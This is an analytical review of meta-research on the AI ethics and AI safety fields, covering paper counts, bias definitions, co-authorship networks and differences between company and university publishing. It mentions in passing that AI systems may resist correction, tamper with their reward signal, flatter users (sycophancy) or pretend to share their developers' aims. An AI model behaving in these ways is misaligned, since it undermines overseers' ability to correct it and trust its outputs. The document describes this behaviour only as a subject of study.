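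- **Disparity:** how far it engages with the unequal effects of AI systems, from "strong" (its main subject) through "medium" and "weak" (a passing mention) to "agnostic" (no mention of effects on people at all).
- **Explicitness:** whether a paper that does discuss unequal effects names the groups that suffer them.

The study classed 52% of the papers as concrete. In their treatment of disparity, it classed 40% as agnostic and 31% as weak. Of the papers mainly about unequal effects, 89% named the groups affected, compared with 37% of those that mentioned such effects in passing. Race and gender were by far the most common dimensions.

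The field was changing quickly, however. Agnostic papers fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while medium and strong papers together rose from 12% to 37%. The fall came from AIES, where the agnostic share dropped from 70% to 34%. FAccT's agnostic share rose from 12% to 22%, but the 2018 figure represents only two papers.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field's attention to marginalised groups "remained shallow". Their labels were consistent: two people coded 91% of the papers, and kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, was above 0.9 for all three judgements. But high agreement only shows that the coders applied the rules in the same way. Birhane and colleagues also argue that ethics should start from power and lived experience, and their rules reflect that view. Someone who thinks a general theorem about fairness can help many groups could accept all the counts and still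 disagree that the field's attention was shallow.

Their strongest evidence comes from how papers treat COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the scores were biased against Black defendants, and its study is among the most cited in the sample. Many of the papers that cite it mention it only briefly or use its data to test a fairer algorithm. Most don't discuss what reoffending means in a justice system that treats some people as more likely to be criminals, and many don't address whether better prediction would help defendants. Exceptions include a study of racial bias in the arrest records themselves. A count of papers by topic could easily classify a paper as being about racial discrimination when it is mainly about an algorithm and uses defendants' records only as test data.

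The people in these datasets are also mostly American. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) found that 84% of FAccT studies looked only at people in Western countries, and 63% only at people in the United States. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) These percentages are based on 128 of the 416 papers FAccT published between 2018 and 2022. The rest had no human data, were only abstracts or tutorials, or did not make clear where the people came from.

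Reusing datasets makes the imbalance worse. The Nokia Bell Labs researchers counted the people in a dataset again each time a paper used it, so the 1,000 applicants in German Credit, which 13 papers used, counted as 13,000 participants. By this count, 93.6% of participants were American. Diversity came only from researchers who collected their own data through local interviews or surveys.

FAccT has a larger share of Western-only studies than two related conferences. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2026), a retrospective of the social media conference ICWSM, cites a share of 37% for ICWSM and 76% for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. But the people studied at ICWSM tend to live in richer and better-educated countries than the people studied at FAccT, which is possible because places such as Japan and South Korea are wealthy but don't count as Western.

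The ICWSM retrospective also shows that a topic can change a lot while its share of papers stays about the same. Research on online communities made up 10.5% of the conference's papers in 2007–11 and 10.0% in 2022–26. Within that research, the share containing words about governance, such as "moderation", rose from 4% to 34%. Across the whole conference, the share of papers with words about harm or misinformation rose from 6% to 38%. Longer abstracts explain only part of this increase, because the share still rose from 6% to 32% when Saha and Chandrasekharan searched only the title and first 100 words. They matched words automatically, so the figures measure how often papers mention harm, not how often it is their main concern.

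### How researchers define bias

In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), Ghosh and Wilson of the University of Washington reviewed ten years of research on bias in AI systems. They searched the ACL Anthology, FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI, screened 727 abstracts and read 189 papers in full. They recorded which biases each paper studied, whether it defined bias, whether it distinguished bias from harm, and whether it included guidance for developers on using the results.

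Gender dominates the sample:

| Aspect of identity | Papers | Share of the 189 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 80% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30% |
| Age | 39 | 21% |
| Religion | 36 | 19% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13% |

Gender was the only subject of 58 papers, and 37 looked at the link between gender and occupation, for example when a translation program treats a doctor as male by default. Only a few papers studied caste, stuttering or lesser-known dialects. Of the 151 gender papers, 138 treated gender as two categories, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation.

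Only 34 papers (18%) explained in words what they meant by bias. Another 61 just gave examples, and 94, half the sample, treated bias as purely mathematical. One of these 94 measured gender bias in an image search by subtracting the number of pictures of one gender from the number of the other, then scaling the result. If a search for "doctor" returns 70 men and 30 women, the difference before scaling is 40. Researchers can easily use this score to check whether a new method narrows the gap, but not to decide whether the right target is an even split or the actual share of women among doctors, or to learn who is worse off because of the pictures.

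(The figure of 94 is a little uncertain. Ghosh and Wilson also give it as the number of papers from the past five years that lack a definition, and elsewhere they put that number at 74.)

The review also finds a gap between academia and industry. 163 papers offered a new method for reducing bias or a new benchmark, but only 20 (11%) explained how to use their findings in a real product. Ghosh and Wilson connect this to the biases that remain in commercial systems. But they acknowledge that page limits may have left no room for such advice, and that they can't know which methods companies adopted. The 11% figure measures how often papers include instructions for developers, so it is weak evidence about what companies do with the research.

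The sample probably makes the field look more technical than it is. Only 19 of the 727 abstracts came from FAccT, and the screening covered only the first 250 search results each for NeurIPS and AAAI. The search also missed papers that used different vocabulary, including one in which people in South Asia discussed how image generators portray them. Even so, a few missing studies could not reverse a margin of 151 papers to 57.

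### Whether safety research is mainly about existential risk

Critics and some supporters of AI safety describe it as a field devoted to preventing human extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) compared this description with the published research. They searched two large academic indexes for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 papers published up to November 2023. After screening them by title and abstract and then by full text, they sorted the remaining 383 by the risks they address.

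The largest of the review's eight categories was "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as classifiers that fail because some training examples are mislabelled. Lack of monitoring, which includes models too opaque to inspect, was second. The smallest was "undesirable behaviour", which includes systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code, and only some of the papers in it discuss existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, that "only a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

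This is evidence against the existential-risk picture as a description of what peer-reviewed papers are about. Silva and Oduro used a much narrower definition of safety and mostly newer papers, and they also found very few whose main topic was closely tied to catastrophe. Since two such different samples gave similar results, the definition of safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The review is much weaker evidence about the community that critics have in mind. "Robust" is an ordinary word in statistics, and one of the four clusters of terms in the results centres on standard classification methods such as support vector machines and random forests. To be included, papers had to state a need for safe AI, but many of their authors may never have considered themselves AI safety researchers. The review also left out most preprints and all posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum,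 two websites where people worried about existential risk publish much of their thinking. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions.

As in Silva and Oduro's counts, a paper's category does not show why someone wrote it. Research on misalignment falls under "lack of control enforcement", along with wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal. People who fear extinction often work on these problems, but they may not mention extinction in a conference paper because the result is useful without it or because they expect reviewers to object.

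For their 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,397 papers from 35 organisations and from individual researchers to the original 383, and compared them with 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES. Safety research now appeared mainly "anticipatory", meaning that it tries to prevent risks from AI systems' capabilities, while ethics research dealt with injustice and tangible harm. Some of this follows from the choice of organisations, which included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Research can also anticipate a risk without expecting extinction. This time, the analysis covered only titles and abstracts.

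Schmidt Sciences and British public research funders paid for the 2025 review. Kasirzadeh argues that extinction by superintelligent AI should not be treated as the only or most urgent reason for AI policy. That view may have influenced how the review frames its results, but anyone who defends the extinction picture still has to explain why so few of the papers mention extinction.

### Disciplinary norms or available data

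In much of this research, the choice of which harm to study seems to depend on which datasets are available. The bias researchers often said so. Their most common reason for choosing gender was that large datasets with gender labels already existed, and they gave a similar reason for using only two genders. Some added that a method that works for gender should also work for other kinds of bias, which makes gender a convenient test case even for researchers more interested in religion or disability.

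This pattern could reflect a disciplinary norm. If reviewers expect results on a familiar benchmark, a student who wants a paper accepted has good reason to use Adult Income or COMPAS. But the same pattern would appear if reviewers had no such preference and data on other groups did not exist. The two explanations are also connected, because someone chose to record sex and not caste in the datasets, and later researchers used what was there. A reader who codes the published papers does not see the projects that people abandoned for lack of data or the submissions that reviewers rejected.

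The missing definitions are better evidence of a norm, because researchers don't need a dataset to explain what they mean by bias. In 2020, a review by Blodgett and colleagues asked language researchers to give that explanation, and by 2025 the review had more than 1,400 citations. Yet Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that defined bias with explicit reference to that request.

Researchers outside engineering also leave key terms undefined. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, read 202 papers on equity and found that only 27% defined it. Some of those definitions conflict, since equity can mean giving people what they need, what they have earned, or the same as everyone else. Papers in human-computer interaction, which has a stronger tradition of qualitative research, defined equity less often than papers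 from the fairness conferences.

There is also some evidence that a lack of data does not rule out research. Ghosh studied how an image generator depicts caste by analysing the pictures it produced, without a large existing dataset, and the review cites this as proof that others could do the same. Septiandri and colleagues found no evidence that ready-made datasets explained why the people in FAccT studies came from a different mix of countries than those in CHI studies. Sample sizes and the authors' own countries did not explain the difference either.

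## Who writes papers with whom

If researchers learn from their colleagues what makes a good question, those who study different harms should mostly have different co-authors. One way to check is a co-authorship network, in which each author is a point and a tie joins any two who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller built such a network for AI ethics and AI safety and called it "deeply insular". The two fields look separate, but less so when you compare the figures with what chance would produce.

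### A network of six authors

Suppose Bea, Chen and Dev study AI safety, and every two of them have written a paper together. Eve, Femi and Grace study AI ethics and have done the same. Dev and Eve have also written a paper together. This makes seven co-authorship ties, six within a field and one between fields.

Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group, here six out of seven, or 86%. The shortest path between two authors is the one with the fewest ties. The shortest path from Bea to Grace has three ties and goes through Dev and then Eve.

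To tell whether 86% is high, we need to compare the real network with a null model, which keeps some of its features and randomises the rest. One kind keeps the ties and shuffles the labels. There are 20 ways to label three of the six people "safety" and three "ethics", and their average homophily is 40%. Only two of the 20 reach 86%, the real labelling and the one that swaps the two labels. Another kind of null model keeps the labels and shuffles the ties, leaving each author with the same number of co-authors.

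Null models matter even more for judging who connects the fields. Dev and Eve connect people in this network regardless of what those people study. All nine shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author include Dev or Eve, but when we shuffle the labels, an average of 87% of the shortest paths between people with different labels still do.

### How much separation is there?

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on ethics or safety. They labelled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, using all their papers, and kept the 4,564 with at least two papers.

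They had no outside funding. Roytburg is a master's student at Carnegie Mellon who works on scalable oversight and interpretability, and previously worked on auditing language tools for bias. The paper argues for bringing the fields together, and evidence of a deep divide strengthens that argument.

Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%. The chance baseline depends on how many groups there are. Of the repeat authors, 27% are pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed. If we paired them at random, the share of same-label pairs would be:

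0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51² ≈ 0.38

If we count only the two pure groups, safety authors make up 55% and ethics authors 45%:

0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51

The second baseline is the better comparison. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and these figures fit the overall 83.1% exactly if safety and ethics are the only two groups. They must then have assigned mixed authors to one group or the other, by a rule the paper doesn't give. With two groups, the baseline can't fall below 50%. Measured against the second baseline, homophily is about 32 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 49.

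That is a substantial gap, but the way authors are labeled accounts for some of it. Roytburg and Miller write that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Under their definitions, any collaboration across the fields must involve a mixed author, because a paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would make at least one of them mixed.

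Co-authors tend to get the same label because the papers they share count towards both of their labels. This would happen even if researchers chose the topic of every paper by tossing a coin. If each author's label was the topic of most of their papers, two authors with three papers each would have the same label 62.5% of the time if they shared one paper, and 75% of the time if they shared two. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this effect and gives a baseline of about 50%, which is too low. A fairer null model would shuffle the topics of the papers and then recalculate the authors' labels.

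### Whether "deeply insular" is right

About half of the repeat authors are mixed, which suggests that the two communities are not closed. But authors may be labeled mixed too easily. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", and the ethics keywords include "transparency", so a few ordinary words could make a specialist appear to work in both fields.

The results on brokers are weaker than they first appear. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, are on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. Their null models give similar figures:

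| Share of shortest paths between the fields | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The figure is already 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so the division between ethics and safety adds only about five points. The larger gap between the real network and the one with shuffled ties shows that this research relies heavily on a few prolific people. This reliance probably has more to do with how AI laboratories write papers than with any divide between ethics and safety.

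Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile, saying that removing well-connected authors reduces it far more than in the null models, but their figures show otherwise. Removing 200 authors cuts the share of paths through the top 5% by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with shuffled ties. Removing 100 authors cuts the share through the top 1% to zero in all three networks.

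Their best evidence of distance between the fields is how many pairs of authors a short path can connect. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. But the preprint's fuller figures complicate this:

| Pairs of authors connected | Within three steps | Within five steps | Within seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
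| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to form loosely connected groups, whereas safety researchers are closer together. The average for same-field pairs is 19.3%, which is also below 21.5%, so crossing between fields doesn't explain the whole shortfall. By seven steps, cross-field pairs no longer differ from the same-field average by a statistically significant amount.

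It would also help to know how often specialists in other neighbouring topics write together. Privacy and fairness both count as ethics, but specialists in the two may seldom do so either. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019) met a similar problem in *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*, when they asked whether researchers prefer co-authors of their own gender. If one field has many more women than another, pooling the two makes same-gender papers look common even if nobody chooses co-authors by gender. In their example, two small fields each score slightly below zero on a scale where zero means no association and 1 means complete separation. The two fields score 0.45 when pooled.

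They therefore shuffled authors mostly within narrow research fields, across 252,413 papers from the JSTOR archive. Of 280 broader fields, 157 showed significant homophily before this adjustment and 82 after it. In computer science, *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) similarly did not reproduce earlier findings that men tend to write with men, and suggested that this might be because it controlled for the structure of the network.

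Ethics and safety authors partly publish in different places, which would also keep them from mixing at random. About a fifth of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection came from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. Shuffling authors only within the same conference and year would show how much homophily remains after accounting for venue.

Co-authorship networks can also miss contact between researchers. Roytburg and Miller's network contains only papers about ethics or safety, so it doesn't link two people whose only joint paper is about faster image recognition. It leaves out the 78% of authors who have only one paper in the collection. Many of them may be students, whose choice of topic most affects what the fields study next.

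### Whether the fields refer to each other

AI ethics and AI safety researchers can learn from each other's work without writing papers together. To look for this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the full text of more than 3,500 papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By the model's scoring, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

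The researchers class 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged", which they define as deliberately refusing to deal with the tensions between the fields. But the scoring can't detect whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper that proves a theorem about private learning may have no reason to discuss runaway AI, yet it would count as disengaged. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Agreement between the model and the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It reached 0.68 and 0.62 only after the researchers had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

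The remaining 91 papers engaged closely with the other field, either building on its work or criticizing it, and they did so much more over values than over engineering. About a third dealt with moral reasoning, and a similar share with how systems learn what people want. None dealt with robustness to attacks, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers.

### How separation could preserve an agenda

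A research agenda can outlast its original cause if the people who pursue it also train and judge newcomers. A doctoral student's first co-authors are usually a supervisor and others in the same laboratory, who pass on their methods and reviewing standards. The topics could therefore stay much the same even after a funder leaves.

Bo and colleagues found some support for this in a survey of 93 ethics and safety researchers and interviews with 17. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less often than those in social research or governance. One interviewee's mentors opposed research with human subjects. Another interviewee, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research.

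Separation between the fields is probably not the main obstacle to research with people. Respondents rated a lack of collaborators as a barrier at 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, below lack of time (2.6) and funding (2.3), and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Most came through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so they may be unusually open to each other's work.

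A small group can also set the agenda within one field. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) mapped 2,502 authors in AI bias research. The first author was in the United States on 48.7% of the papers, and on 58.3% of those about general definitions and methods, which the other areas tend to borrow. In the smallest area, fairness in systems that learn from networks, the University of Virginia accounted for 65% of the contributions from leading institutions and Oxford for 25%.

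Shrestha and colleagues, most of them at a research centre in Nepal, warn that such concentration may limit the field to the methods and concerns of a few groups. Their data show who writes the papers, but not whether a more varied group would have chosen other questions. The smallest area has only 38 papers, and few people may have joined it simply because it is new.

### Why a network cannot show what caused the separation

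Co-authorship records are no better than lists of publications at separating selection from influence. If Ana, the hypothetical student who moved from lending software to deceptive models, now writes only with safety researchers, she may have sought them out because her interests had already changed, or they may have changed her interests. Her grant may also have led her to both the topic and the colleagues by paying for a desk in their building.

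Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers usually can't separate three things by observing a network: similar people forming ties, people influencing those they have ties with, and people's own traits shaping what they do. Separating them takes strong assumptions about how people behave or how completely the data describe them. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight, so anyone who didn't know about the injuries could conclude that one friend's weight had affected the other's.

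The problem also affects explanations based on researchers' training. Shalizi and Thomas found that simple imitation can produce a correlation between a lasting trait and a choice, even when the trait gives no reason for the choice. If philosophers mostly write with other philosophers and copy each other's topics, philosophy departments could end up doing a lot of research on extinction even if nothing in a philosophical education favours it. A correlation between researchers' degrees and the harms they study would therefore be weak evidence that the degree caused the choice.

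If authors usually changed topic before they gained co-authors in the other field, influence from those co-authors would be a less likely cause of the change. This would be only weak evidence, because people often talk for years before they publish together. A better test would use collaborators who began working together for reasons other than shared interests, such as students whom a department assigned to supervisors by lottery.

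## What companies publish compared with universities

AI companies hire many of their researchers from universities. If company ties shape research, people with similar training should publish on different harms depending on where they work. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about language models, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias, privacy and policy.

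The researchers work at the Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project and argue that companies should open their usage records to outsiders. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded them.

Many of the papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among them, a method called fractional authorship. If a paper has two authors at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the study, OpenAI gets half a paper, Stanford gets a quarter, and the last quarter isn't counted. A professor who chose the topic counts the same as a student who ran one experiment. By this method, the companies have 1,527 papers and the universities have 3,578.

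The company figures mostly describe Google and Microsoft. Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, accounts for 969 of the company papers and Microsoft for 369. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have just over 60 each. Meta's total is probably too low because the team did not collect papers from the company's website.

Safety as a whole makes up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), but company research concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Universities do most of the work on ethics and bias.

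Strauss and colleagues write that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias, which may be too strong. They gave each paper a single label, and their definition of alignment includes making a system harmless, so a company paper on training a chatbot not to insult minorities could be labeled alignment rather than ethics or bias.

They also criticise companies for studying models in the laboratory instead of in use, but in testing and evaluation research, universities do this about as often. When the team had two language models sort the testing papers, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use, and the share was roughly the same for companies and universities.

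Company papers have influence out of proportion to their number, averaging 78 citations each compared with 22 for university papers. But a few papers can change these figures a lot. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, none of which are in the data, while OpenAI's total in the data was 17,709.

### Which harms companies study less

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words linked to eight high-risk areas. These areas account for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The team concludes that company laboratories "severely neglect" the risks of systems in use.

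A specialisation index helps to locate the gap. It divides a topic's share of company papers by its share of university papers:

index = (company papers on the topic ÷ 1,527) ÷ (university papers on the topic ÷ 3,578)

An index of 1 means the topic takes up the same share of papers in both groups. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation (0.52% of their total) and universities published 53 (1.48%), so the index is about 0.35.

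| Area | Company papers | University papers | Index | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.35 | 0.17–0.74 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.20–0.81 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 0.59 | 0.28–1.2 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.27–2.0 |
| Persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.34–2.2 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 1.1 | 0.45–2.7 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.26–9.3 |
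| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.5 |

The last column allows for chance variation in such small counts. It is approximate, partly because the counts are sums of fractions of papers. Only the indexes for misinformation, medicine and accuracy differ clearly from 1. Two more company papers on persuasion and similar behaviour would have raised that topic's index from 0.88 to 1.17.

Companies publish relatively little on misinformation and medicine, but their share on accuracy, which covers false answers and coding errors, is twice that of universities. The claim that companies neglect harms is therefore too general. Accuracy errors make a product less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. The index for the other seven areas combined is about 0.56.

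Universities don't study these eight areas much either. About 94% of their generative AI papers concern none of them, so a company that matched universities would still publish very little on these areas.

Even the clearest gaps between what companies and universities publish partly reflect research that isn't about harm. Only 26% of the papers on medicine and 18% of those on finance count as safety research, and many of the others may be about using language models in hospitals or banks. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, which give their researchers access to patients' records and clinicians.

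The index also cannot be calculated for a topic with no papers from either companies or universities. The search for persuasion and similar behaviour included "addictive", "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and "reward-hacking", but none of the papers it found covers addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. The figure of 0.88 is therefore no evidence that companies study these harms as much as universities do.

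### What three companies published on safety

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, studied safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in more detail in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They defined safety research as work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, which leaves out most research on bias, and found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024.

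Human feedback, a category that includes alignment training and scalable oversight, accounted for 39% of the papers. Another 24% dealt with interpretability, 13% with robustness and 11% with safety evaluations. One paper studied model organisms (models trained to misbehave), and none studied how to control a model that might be misaligned.

To explain the pattern, Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for each topic:

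- **Reputation:** whether the research attracts customers and staff, or prevents an embarrassing incident.
- **Regulation:** whether it helps a company comply with current or future rules.
- **Usefulness:** whether it also makes the product better.

Research on training chatbots with human feedback helps a company's reputation, legal position and products. The training makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or give criminal advice, and much more helpful. Companies have less reason to publish research on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. A demonstration that a model can deceive people may alarm the public and encourage new rules, and a company that knew of a flaw is easier to sue for negligence. Model organisms are also simpler than the latest products, so the results are less likely to improve those products.

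This reasoning is plausible, but it is a weak test of whether incentives caused the pattern. All three incentives also favor robustness research, yet it had only 10 papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies keep much of this work private because it could help attackers. That may be true, but if incentives can explain a high number of papers and secrecy can explain a low number, the explanation is hard to prove wrong.

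Their forecasts are more informative, because later publications can show whether they were right. They expected companies to do somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). They did not expect incentives to shift much towards research on model organisms, safety when several AI systems interact, or alternative designs that are safer from the start.

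A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to find 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026. BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work, supported it with a grant.

| Topic | Three companies, 2022–24 (80 papers) | Forecast for companies | All authors at three conferences, 2019–26 (2,328 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 31 | No large fall | 621 |
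| Interpretability | 19 | No large fall | 657 |
| Power-seeking, honesty and deception | 6 | Some growth | 34 |
| Control | 0 | Some growth | 9 |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Little change | 45 |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little change | 5 |

The two sets of papers are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so these companies contributed to at most about a tenth of them. The conference figures mostly reflect what other researchers chose to study. Human feedback and interpretability are still large topics among the conference papers, and model organisms are still rare.

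Company blogs give a different impression. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort 378 publications on the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by title. The share about safety fell steadily at Anthropic and rose slightly at the other two. But a reader pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog and listed 15 examples from it, including a guide to reproducing a demonstration in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims, and an open-source copy of a model organism.

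The forecast about model organisms therefore looks right for conference papers but less so for Anthropic's blog. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that Anthropic had pioneered such research and might continue it against its commercial incentives.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the technical documents for seven families of models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Misuse also received more attention in the last two years of their 2022–25 sample, both in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Strauss and colleagues excluded such documents, so their count misses some of the testing that companies publish.

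### Responsible AI research before ChatGPT

The best source on a much wider range of companies covers an earlier period. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) starts with 1,771 firms that held at least one American AI patent. It uses the firms' 679,919 peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 and 5.3 million papers from 100 universities that lead in computer science. The four researchers work at American universities, three of them in business schools.

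The researchers trained a classifier to recognise "responsible AI", meaning research on the ethical and social implications of AI, using positive examples from three ethics conferences, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO. The classifier also used information about where a paper appeared. It was therefore good at finding research similar to the work at those conferences, but could easily miss company research on topics such as safe exploration by robots. A keyword search and a language model gave similar results.

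Of the 519 firms that published any AI research, 34.5% published at least one paper on responsible AI. This figure gives a firm with a single AI paper the same weight as Google, so many of the firms with no responsible AI papers may publish very little AI research. Comparing the 100 firms with the most AI papers to the 100 universities is more informative. On average, the firms devoted a smaller share of their research to responsible AI than the universities did, although IBM, Google and Microsoft were comparable to elite universities.

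Companies were also slower to join the ethics conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 29% to 37% at general AI conferences but stayed between about 20% and 23% at the ethics conferences. However, half of the 50 most-cited papers from the ethics conferences had a company author.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of 391 responsible AI papers written entirely at companies with those of 10,408 written entirely at universities, grouping the abstracts by vocabulary. Company papers clustered around bias, fairness, explanation and interaction between people and AI, while university papers focused more on moral questions, human rights, accountability and the environment. Privacy was common in both.

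The larger number of university papers does not explain the companies' narrower range, because the results were similar when the team used only 400 university papers. Leaving out papers written jointly by companies and universities may have exaggerated how narrow the range is, though, because a company engineer who wants to write about human rights may well do so with a law professor.

The difference may also come from discipline, since universities employ philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies and universities worked on largely similar themes at general AI conferences, where authors' training probably varies less. Comparing companies with computer science departments alone would help show how much of the difference comes from the employer.

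This study found that companies write about bias, while Strauss and colleagues found little such work at companies. Both looked at how companies' papers divide by topic, but they covered different papers. This study covered responsible AI papers up to 2022, while Strauss and colleagues covered a much broader group of safety papers on generative AI, most of which appeared later. Bias could be a leading topic in the first group and a minor one in the second.

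The last part of the study checks patents for signs that companies apply the research. Patents cited 88 responsible AI papers by company authors and 396 by university authors. For papers on other AI, the figures were 7,532 and 15,236. Patents on AI itself cited 3 responsible AI papers by company authors and 17 by university authors.

These small numbers are weak evidence that companies ignore the research. The data on AI patents end in 2018, the year FAccT first met, so most of the literature did not yet exist. There is also much less responsible AI research to cite. Patents cited 2.6 university papers on responsible AI for every 100 on other AI, and about 1.2 company papers for every 100. Ahmed and colleagues use 2.5 to 100 as their reference line for how much of each a research institution publishes. The university papers do not clearly fall short of that ratio, but the company papers do.

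Companies can also use research without patenting anything. IBM, for example, released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness.

### Commercial interest

Commercial interest explains several of these patterns well. Companies publish relatively often on accuracy, which customers notice, and on explaining a model's decisions, which regulators may require. They publish relatively little on misinformation, and nothing in the sample concerns chatbots that people find hard to stop using. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed usage records can reveal bias or manipulation, which would expose a company to lawsuits.

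This explanation does not fit everything that companies publish. Anthropic published an unflattering result about training on human feedback, a method it relies on. Its research on sycophancy found that this training can lead a model to give agreeable answers instead of correct ones.

Commercial interest also cannot easily explain why universities neglect the same harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only 10 papers on cognitive or mental health among roughly 18,000 at leading machine-learning and language conferences in 2025. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities when people hand tasks over to AI. Most papers at such conferences have no company author.

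Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, suggest that academics follow the industry's lead because companies have the money, computing power and talent. Grants from companies to academics could have a similar effect. Another reason they give, unrelated to companies, is that a researcher can recognise a violent image from the image alone, whereas dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations. They acknowledge that their list of causes relies heavily on their own perception.

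### Comparative advantage

Companies and universities may also divide the work according to what each does best. Companies have the largest models and the computers to train them, which suits alignment research, while universities have hospitals, law schools and social scientists. If so, companies' low share of research on medicine is no more suspicious than universities' low share of research on training very large models.

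Companies devote a smaller share of their papers than universities do to the high-risk areas that Strauss and colleagues searched, even though the companies hold the usage records. This counts against tractability as the main explanation for what companies publish. Commercial interest, or a reluctance to publish what they already know, fits the pattern better.

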